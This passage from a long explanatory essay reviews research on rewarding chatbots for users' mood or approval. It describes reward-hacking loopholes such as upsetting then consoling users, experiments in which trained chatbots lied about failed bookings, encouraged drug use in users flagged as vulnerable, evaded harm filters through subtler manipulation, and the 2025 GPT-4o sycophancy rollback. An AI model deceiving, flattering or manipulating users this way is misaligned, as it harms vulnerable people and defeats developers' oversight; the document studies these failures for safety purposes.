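$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - s_{t-1}) = s_T - s_0$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Compare a user who rises steadily through 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 with one whom the chatbot upsets and consoles twice, through 50, 30, 60, 40 and 70. The table shows what four versions of the reward would pay.

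| Reward | Steady rise | Upset and console |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 20 | 20 |
| Rises count, falls count as zero | 20 | 60 |
| Changes with a discount of 0.9 per turn | 17.2 | 12.7 |
| Potential-based form with the same discount | −4.07 | −4.07 |

If drops in mood count as zero, the chatbot can triple its reward by hurting the user twice and restoring their mood each time. A developer might choose this rule to avoid punishing a chatbot for delivering sad news. *MICA* doesn't have this loophole, because its reward is negative whenever the distance grows.

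*MICA* calculates its returns by discounting the plain changes, so a chatbot gains nothing by upsetting the user early, but it can gain a little by lifting the user's mood temporarily. If flattery lifts a user by 20 points and the effect wears off one turn later, a discount of 0.9 gives a return of 20 − 18 = 2 points for no lasting improvement. With *MICA*'s discount of 0.95, the return is 1 point.

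Potential-based shaping removes this profit from passing ups and downs. It assigns a value $\Phi$, called a potential, to each state and pays $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for moving from one state to the next. With the user's score as the potential, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma s_{t+1} - s_t\right) = \gamma^T s_T - s_0$$

For both users this is 0.6561 × 70 − 50, or about −4.07. The negative sign does no harm, since training responds to differences between conversations. For conversations with the same number of turns, the result depends only on where the user starts and ends.

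The cancellation applies to recorded scores, which can drift away from the user's feelings. Like RLVER's simulator, *MICA*'s judge estimates only the change at each turn, and the program adds it to a running total. Suppose a remark lowers the user's mood by 20 points, but the judge subtracts only 10 and then adds the full 20 when she recovers. Each round of hurt and comfort adds 10 points to her recorded score, although she feels the same as before.

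RAPO avoids the problem more simply. Each training example starts from a conversation in ESConv and ends with one reaction, so the policy can't upset a user and then console them. Stopping after one reaction also keeps the policy from learning that an uncomfortable question may help several turns later.

### What the shaping theorem protects

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that a developer can add a difference in potential to an existing reward without changing which policy is best. Any other kind of supplement may change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the task. The paper traces some well-known bugs in supplementary rewards to supplements that lacked the potential-based form.

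This guarantee depends on the existing reward. A booking system that earns 80 points for the right train could also receive a potential-based supplement for the user's mood. The supplement might help it learn faster, but the best policy would still be the one that books best. For the guarantee to hold exactly in conversations that end, the potential must be zero after the last turn. The supplement then totals −50 for any user whose mood starts at 50, whatever the chatbot says, so it can't favour one policy over another.

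*MICA* is inspired by shaping, but it has no other reward to supplement. Its chatbots learn to improve the user's final state because that state still counts toward the reward, whereas in a true supplement it would cancel out. The theorem therefore can't show that *MICA* trains chatbots toward the right goal. If the job-seeker goes from 50 to 70 along a given path, each reward in the table is the same whether flattery or honest help caused the change.

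### Lowering the starting score

An emotion-change reward also depends on when the program first measures the user's mood. Suppose the user arrives at 50, but the first reading comes after the chatbot's opening message. If that message is cold enough to lower her to 30, a final score of 70 earns 40 points instead of 20. Even the potential-based form would reward this, because a lower $s_0$ raises the total. The first reading could come late by accident if the chatbot speaks first, or if the user opens with "hi", which gives an emotion detector no sign of her mood.

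The remedy is to take the reading before the chatbot has said anything. *MICA*'s judge does this by rating the user's needs in advance, and CheerBots used the user's opening message. With real users who return, the problem comes back between conversations. If someone leaves at 70 on Monday and returns at 40 on Tuesday, the chatbot can gain another 30 points by bringing them back to 70, and it loses none for the overnight fall. Training on separate conversations wouldn't teach a chatbot to cause such falls. But a company that chose between versions of its chatbot by the average gain per conversation could favour one that leaves people worse off between conversations.

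The reward formulas make these exploits possible, but no published experiment appears to have found a trained chatbot using them. *MICA* and Ye and colleagues don't report looking for them. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports the closest result, severe reward hacking when an empathetic chatbot was trained against a model that gives only a score. That hacking exploited a flaw in the scoring model, whereas a chatbot could earn reward by upsetting and then consoling a user even if every mood reading were accurate.

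A test would be fairly easy, because *MICA*'s environment already records a change for every turn. Developers could check whether early falls followed by large recoveries become more common during training, and whether they disappear when the reward changes. They would still need to test with people to learn whether real users follow the simulated pattern. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), which trains chatbots on simulated users' thoughts and feelings, also calls for tests with other simulators and with people to see whether simulated gains carry over to real conversations.

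## Training experiments on user approval and on warmth

Chatbots have learned to exploit rewards for user approval, which are closely related to rewards for improving the user's mood. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use, theft and gambling in users who would reward them for it.

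The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and some safety training. In each round, the chatbot answered a new batch of simulated users, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 as the user would. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one, so it could distinguish answers that would get the same whole number. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations supplied about ten examples of each. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then trained the chatbot to make replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it doesn't need two rated answers to the same message. The rounds continued with the updated chatbot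 until ratings stopped rising.

### What the chatbots learned

The simulated users came in four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | What the user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or take drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Replies without errors | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
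| Advice on risky actions | Replies that pleased a user who had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In the version Williams and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, a chef who has survived an overdose asks whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot calls it a great idea. Another user wants a table for an anniversary, and the chatbot says the reservation succeeded although the restaurant's system is down. The chatbot's instructions had pointed out that the user couldn't see the error message.

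The setting about risky actions is closest to an emotion reward. Its instructions to the rater described the user as emotional and likely to rate replies by how they felt. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot suggests taking a break. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the chatbot celebrates with them. Williams and colleagues had arranged for such choices to turn out pleasantly, so the chatbot could raise its rating by getting users to do something dangerous. A reward based on a perfect measure of the patient's mood would have favored the same advice.

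Before training, the chatbot gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some in the setting about risky actions. Harm increased within a few rounds of training. On the most harmful therapy topics, the share of harmful replies to users who wanted validation eventually reached 100%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Political sycophancy was already common and became more extreme. The starting model's safety training did not prevent these changes, even though the algorithm found better-rated replies only by random sampling.

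### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. A vulnerable minority rewarded the chatbot for validating harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded it for advising against such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable share shrank.

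This selectivity makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a developer who reads 100 at random has a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance of seeing none of them. If the developer does find a harmful conversation, it may look like a rare mistake.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart because it received notes about each user, written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and presented as a memory of earlier conversations. Claude was instructed to give vulnerable users a trait implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist, and it described the others as independent. The rater also received different instructions for the two groups. On overspending, for example, the rater was told that a vulnerable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision", while the other kind of user would want it to advise against the decision.

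A few words in the notes about a user changed one trained chatbot's advice on whether to try methamphetamine. Without notes, the chatbot strongly advised against it. When the notes described the user as depending on the chatbot's guidance and taking its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

Such a clear label matters most when vulnerable users are rare. Suppose that validation gains as many rating points with a vulnerable user as it loses with anyone else. It then pays only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Starting from 2%, the odds after seeing a cue are

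$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{vulnerable})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{other})}$$

so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A trait written into one group's notes on purpose can easily meet that standard. A lonely or hesitant message from a real person might not.

Williams and colleagues also tested weaker cues, but with vulnerable users making up half of the population. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red faster than it had the gullible ones, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, there were no notes, and the opening messages revealed little about which group a user belonged to. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message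 but could do so after two.

In the hardest test, conversations with both groups began identically, so the chatbot had to learn about users from their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. It could identify many vulnerable users without a label, but it also behaved harmfully toward some users who hadn't rewarded validation. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are, and the calculation above suggests that both would fall if only 2% of users were vulnerable.

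### Safety data and a filter

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public collections of safety data to each round of training. This did little, even when the added examples made up as much as 75% of the training examples. One plausible reason is that they taught the chatbot how to behave in general but didn't include the particular users whose ratings favoured harm.

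They also tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. Different versions used a simple harmful-or-harmless question, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. Another used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better versions didn't add up when they were combined.

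The filter worked poorly. In therapy talk and politics, it caught most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it missed were much milder, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from them. If a slightly indulgent reply earns a better rating than a firm one, training favours indulgence, and the chatbot can become more indulgent than any example it has seen. The judge used for filtering might do better at blocking harmful replies before users see them, though the chatbot would still produce them.

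In the booking setting, the judge had access to the error messages and classed hiding them from the user as deception, so it removed the outright lies but missed subtler tricks. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started to talk users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll describes a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot remarks that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with something shorter. Carroll compares removing such tricks to a game of whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each one is removed. This trick is also harder to discover than the lie, since a user who was told a failed booking had succeeded will find out on arriving without a ticket, but a user who was talked out of booking may never suspect anything.

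The chatbot's reasoning is also an unreliable warning sign. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to write down its thoughts before answering, which it had not done in training. In these thoughts, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, but the chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. A developer searching the thoughts would find few openly malicious motives, although the chatbot quite often proposed manipulating users for their supposed benefit.

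### Why sycophancy tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests on the trained chatbots. In one, the chatbot answers quiz questions that come with remarks such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, it gives feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and the test measures whether the feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. They also tested for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had rewarded harm. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

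Quiz questions don't contain the notes that triggered the selective behaviour. They also measure a different behaviour, since a chatbot can correct a user about a capital city and still support the same user's plan to steal. But the learned behaviour did spread beyond its original setting, as a chatbot trained only to advise on risky actions also lied about bookings.

The added safety data made this problem worse. It lowered the scores for sycophancy and toxicity without removing the harm in therapy talk, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. Testing with users like those in training would be more informative, but outside evaluators usually can't see the developer's training conversations.

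### How far the result applies to emotion rewards

Williams and colleagues used ratings as the reward, not measured emotions, and they had told the simulated vulnerable users to want affirmation. A reward based on emotion would create the same incentive only if harmful validation also made users feel better. It probably would for a gambler who wants permission to continue, at least until the gambler ran out of money. Rewarding the change in a user's emotion would favour encouragement over a warning, just as rewarding its level would.

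The selective behaviour is relevant to RLVER because supporting people well includes recognising that one user wants advice and another wants agreement. The therapy chatbot used the same skill to find users who would reward it for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues note that personalisation can look like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers.

The comparison is also limited because Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, and today's leading systems may be better at recognising vulnerable users and refusing to harm them. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harm rose significantly there too. An earlier series of experiments with a different training algorithm gave similar results, though the models learned more slowly and less reliably. A quirk of Llama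 or KTO is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but all these experiments used the same artificial users.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well. They say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They also argue that a small minority of users who reward manipulation is enough for it to emerge, and that such a minority plausibly exists because people like to have their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. An experiment with real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so they cite a study by Wen and others in which training led chatbots to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions.

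This is a good answer to the objection that few people would reward harmful advice. It is less convincing on whether a chatbot could identify those people, because the 2% experiment relied on notes that Claude had written to reveal them. Commercial chatbots store memories of their users, and months of conversation may reveal as much as those notes did, but showing this would require a test with realistic histories in which 2% of users are vulnerable.

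### Training models to sound warmer

Emotion rewards tend to make chatbots sound more caring, as they did for Jaques and colleagues and in RLVER. This style may itself lead to mistakes, apart from any effect of rewarding users' approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to imitate warmer replies, without using any reward, and checked whether the models made more mistakes.

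GPT-4o produced the training material by rewriting 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions, which were to keep every factual detail, express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. The five models trained on this material ranged from Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. After two passes through it, their replies scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

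Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models general-knowledge and medical questions, along with questions designed to elicit common misconceptions or conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm one might answer that coughing is an "interesting response".

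The average increase in errors, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in a press release that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures presumably describe particular models and conditions, because they are higher than the average for any of the four tasks. The overall average is still substantial, since it means that errors rose by about 60% in relative terms.

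Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the same questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Additional errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

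Of the personal remarks, expressions of sadness widened the gap most, by 60%, while anger and happiness had no significant effect. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. Sad users often talk to emotional-support chatbots, so testing such a chatbot with neutral questions would underestimate its errors.

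### Separating warmth from other effects of training

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warm style was responsible for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but this explained little of the increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

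In their most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models across all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore didn't by itself cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

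The cold version of GPT-4o needed a gentler training setting than the warm one because its training was less stable, although the other two models used the same settings for both versions. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the styles also differ in more than warmth. The instructions for warm replies asked for validation and reassurance, and a rewriter following them might soften the content of a correction as well as its tone. The team checked 50 rewritten replies, about 1.4% of the total, for changes in meaning. Some of the sycophancy could therefore come from learning to validate people, and the friendly tone could contribute less than the headline suggests. This distinction hardly matters for emotion rewards, because they tend to encourage both validation and a friendly tone.

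Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues connect their findings with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it was too flattering, but they don't claim that every way of making a chatbot warmer would reduce its accuracy.

The warm models kept their mathematical ability but agreed more often with mistaken users, so RLVER's stable scores on mathematics and programming don't rule out a similar problem. A better check would be to ask RLVER's chatbot the same factual questions before and after training, with a sad remark and a wrong belief attached.

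## BlenderBot and ChatGPT: learning from the reactions of real users

Williams and colleagues had to simulate the users whose ratings taught their chatbots to manipulate. A company with a public chatbot has real users, who react to its replies without being asked. Meta published such conversations from its public chatbot, BlenderBot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot and 3.1 million from its users, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, to learn which replies draw a good reaction.

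### Choosing a reply by the reaction it is likely to get

Pang and colleagues labelled each of BlenderBot's messages as good or bad according to what the user did next. In the simplest version, a message was good if the user answered at all. Two other versions required an answer of at least 5 or at least 20 words. The emotional versions used two existing classifiers, one that sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, and one that picks from seven categories, including joy, anger and sadness. Depending on the version, a message counted as good if the user's answer had at least five words and was positive, not negative, or joyful.

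They added the length condition because the classifiers work poorly on very short texts, and because a very short answer often means that the user has lost interest. The condition also filters out some polite messages. The job-seeker's "haha, thanks, you're sweet" has only four words, so it would not count in favour of Reply B. Her sarcastic "Great, five tips, just what I needed" has seven, so it would count in favour of Reply C if the classifier scored it as positive.

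Users can react to a reply only after BlenderBot sends it, so Pang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the label from the conversation and the proposed reply, much as HappyBot did. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted score. This method leaves the policy unchanged, but it can still change behaviour a lot. In the earlier example, the starting model flattered the job-seeker 10% of the time. If flattery always scores highest, the program picks a flattering reply whenever at least one of the 20 candidates is flattering, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

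BlenderBot's predictors were much less reliable than in that example. On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, they were right between 60% and 76% of the time. They were best at predicting answers of 20 words or more, and their predictions of joyful answers were right 67.5% of the time. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict anger or disgust, but dropped that signal because the predictions were right only about 55% of the time. The method could therefore favour replies likely to please users, but had no direct way to avoid angering them.

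### Joyful answers compared with long ones

Five online workers voted on each pair of replies, comparing a chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, labelled whether replies were controversial, unfriendly or insincere, and whether they asked for information. Its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

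| Reaction used to pick the reply | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
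| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 49.0% |

Choosing BlenderBot's replies for positive user reactions kept it more civil than choosing them for long user answers. Choosing replies likely to make the user joyful halved the share of controversial ones, while choosing replies likely to keep the user talking increased it. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking people into one more answer. A long answer can also be a tirade against the chatbot, but it still counts as a success under the length signals.

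The last row is best compared with the plain five-word signal, because the two differ only in the joy requirement. Adding that requirement cut controversial replies from 19% to 8.5% and unfriendly ones from 9.5% to 6%. Each percentage is based on 200 replies, so the first drop, from 38 replies to 17, is unlikely to be chance, but the second, from 19 to 12, could be.

The emotional signals weren't clearly better for overall quality. The 20-word signal had the largest lead, though not by enough to separate it from joy. The workers' instructions defined a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which should have favoured the emotional signals. Picking the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3 points. In a direct comparison with those replies, the ones chosen for joy won 33% of the time and lost 29%.

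The study is less informative about flattery. Flattery is nearly the opposite of hostility, so a signal that reduces hostility could increase flattery. The closest measure is insincerity, which was 2.5 percentage points higher with the joy signal than in ordinary replies. The difference is five replies out of 200, too few to show an increase, but there is no sign of improvement either. Nobody checked whether the chosen replies agreed with users' mistakes.

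Most of the signals made BlenderBot ask for information more often, and with the joy signal the share of off-topic requests rose from 3% to 8%. The length condition may be responsible, since asking a question is an easy way to get a five-word reply. BlenderBot seems to have learned to ask more questions without the direct reward for them that Jaques and colleagues' chatbots had exploited.

Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy could also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad luck. They add that reinforcement learning on these signals would need some protection against reward gaming, because the predictors are imperfect. They never sent the new replies to BlenderBot's users, so the study doesn't show whether replies chosen for predicted joy bring users joy.

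### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a signal from users to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

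OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

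OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The documented signal was therefore users' approval. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a reward based on users' moods, whether detected from text, voice or face. Approval and mood often rise together, as they probably would if the job-seeker read Reply B. But someone furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees the colleague is a monster, and end the conversation angrier than before. An emotion-change reward with an accurate detector would have penalized that reply. The update is therefore only indirect evidence about rewarding how users feel, though it is good evidence about rewarding what they like.

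### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

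The company chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, a decision it has since called wrong.

The A/B test was hardly an independent check. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the model. If training makes a model better at getting thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. RLVER had the same weakness when DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing.

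The trial is also a second round of selection. A company that tries several versions and releases the one people like best is selecting for approval, and would still be doing so if it removed the thumbs-up reward from training.

### How far OpenAI's accounts establish a cause

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April while it was still investigating. On 2 May it gave a more specific but more cautious account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

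Changes that look harmless individually could do this in combination. Suppose the main reward favours the honest Reply A over the flattering Reply B by 5 points, and three changes each move the balance 2 points towards B. A developer who tests the changes one at a time finds A still ahead by 3 points, but with all three in place, B leads by 1. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't included its actual weights in either account.

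Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't identify the cause. It is also slightly unclear whether the thumbs-up reward was new. The first account describes such ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes an additional reward introduced by this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the company's first use of such a reward and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

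There is a good theoretical reason to suspect the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user's mistake, and let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ be the average rewards for agreeing and for correcting. With a strong KL penalty, whose price is $\beta$ as before, the share of agreeing replies changes by approximately

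$$\frac{p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)}{\beta}$$

The same formula applies to flattery. In the job-seeker example, the flattering reply scored 1.10 and the other two averaged 0.27, weighted by how often the model gives them. With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula predicts a rise of about 4 percentage points from 10%, which agrees with the exact result of 14% given earlier.

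Under such light training, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of reply gets the higher average reward. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user. A model that almost always corrects mathematical errors will therefore barely change, while one that might either praise or criticize a business plan can change a lot. This may partly explain why OpenAI's tests of mathematics and coding showed no warning signs, though the company doesn't offer that explanation.

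In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favour agreement on some prompts, and that this bias predicts which way the model will drift. But they didn't test ChatGPT, and they describe the existing evidence that preference training increases sycophancy as mostly observational, with the possible causes not yet separated.

OpenAI could separate some of them. It could use the thumbs-up reward to score the older GPT-4o's replies to mistaken users, and check whether agreement scores higher than correction. A more expensive test would repeat the April training without that reward and change nothing else. Neither account includes results from such tests. OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up reward contributed, which is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't show that the update would have been fine without it.

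### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These measures address April's failure fairly directly, because the experts' unease would now count as evidence.

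OpenAI's commitments on emotional reliance were vaguer. The company was already researching this and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects the user's own views or mood, but the work wasn't yet part of its checks before release. OpenAI acknowledged that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

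OpenAI did not say it would stop using the ratings. In its first account, it said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery whose appeal wears off, but less with false comfort that keeps the job-seeker satisfied for weeks.

Long-term signals are also hard to learn from, as Han and colleagues cautioned. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages and words a BlenderBot user would send, but their predictors were right less than 60% of the time, and the team dropped both signals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on designing chatbots for users' well-being, argue that training therefore drifts towards whatever a developer can measure often and immediately.

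OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities and adjust the chatbot's behaviour through immediate feedback. This would help people who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it could ask for more. The company has found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Williams and colleagues' chatbots used similar notes about users to identify those who would reward harmful advice.

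User complaints led to a correction of the April update within days, but complaints don't reliably make chatbots more honest. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when the chatbot was too affirming and again when it became cold.

### Hume AI's claims about learning from voices

Hume AI, a voice technology company, has come closest to advertising a commercial product trained with an emotion reward. In March 2024 it launched the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a voice assistant that other companies can build into their products. Its announcement, *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, claims that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Alan Cowen, then the chief executive, argued in the announcement that AI systems are held back by "superficial human ratings" and should learn directly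 from "proxies of human happiness".

The announcement doesn't give a reward formula or a test of this learning. It also leaves unclear whether EVI was already being trained on users' reactions or whether this was only planned. In *Introducing EVI 2, our new foundational AI voice model*, Cowen later described fine-tuning on signs of happiness during everyday use as the focus of "ongoing research", which suggests the method was still unfinished when the second version came out.

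Hume did publish tests of the third version, from 2025. In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen reports that people talked to EVI 3 and GPT-4o for one to three minutes each, without knowing which was which, and tried to get the AI to say something interesting. They rated EVI 3 higher on all seven qualities, including empathy, naturalness and amusement. In another test, participants asked the same question while acting out nine emotions, and rated EVI 3 better at recognizing eight of them. TestingCatalog's *Hume AI released EVI 3 a new personalized voice AI model* reports 1,720 participants.

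The company ran these tests on its own product, and they measured how good the conversation seemed. They didn't compare a version trained on users' expressions with one trained without them, or measure whether anyone felt better afterwards. Cowen says Hume did use reinforcement learning on EVI 3, but to improve the qualities people prefer in a voice. Acted emotions are also easier to recognize than real ones, since an actor wants the listener to notice.

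In an undated article, *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, Hume has since proposed training voice models on a different kind of reward, learned from recordings that many human raters have labelled. The raters judge, for example, whether the delivery suited the moment and whether the reply acknowledged what the user's voice conveyed. A chatbot can score well even if the user remains sad, so there is less incentive to cheer people up by any means. But this reward again relies on human ratings, which Cowen had wanted to move beyond, and raters can like flattery too.

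Hume also wants developers to keep this reward separate from the one for completing the task, so that a model can't make up for an unhelpful answer by being warm, or for treating an upset customer roughly by completing the booking. The article presents no experiment showing that this works. Cowen may pursue the idea elsewhere. Google DeepMind agreed in January 2026 to license Hume's technology and hire him and several of its engineers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, which cites Wired.

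## Studies of people: when feeling better and being better off come apart

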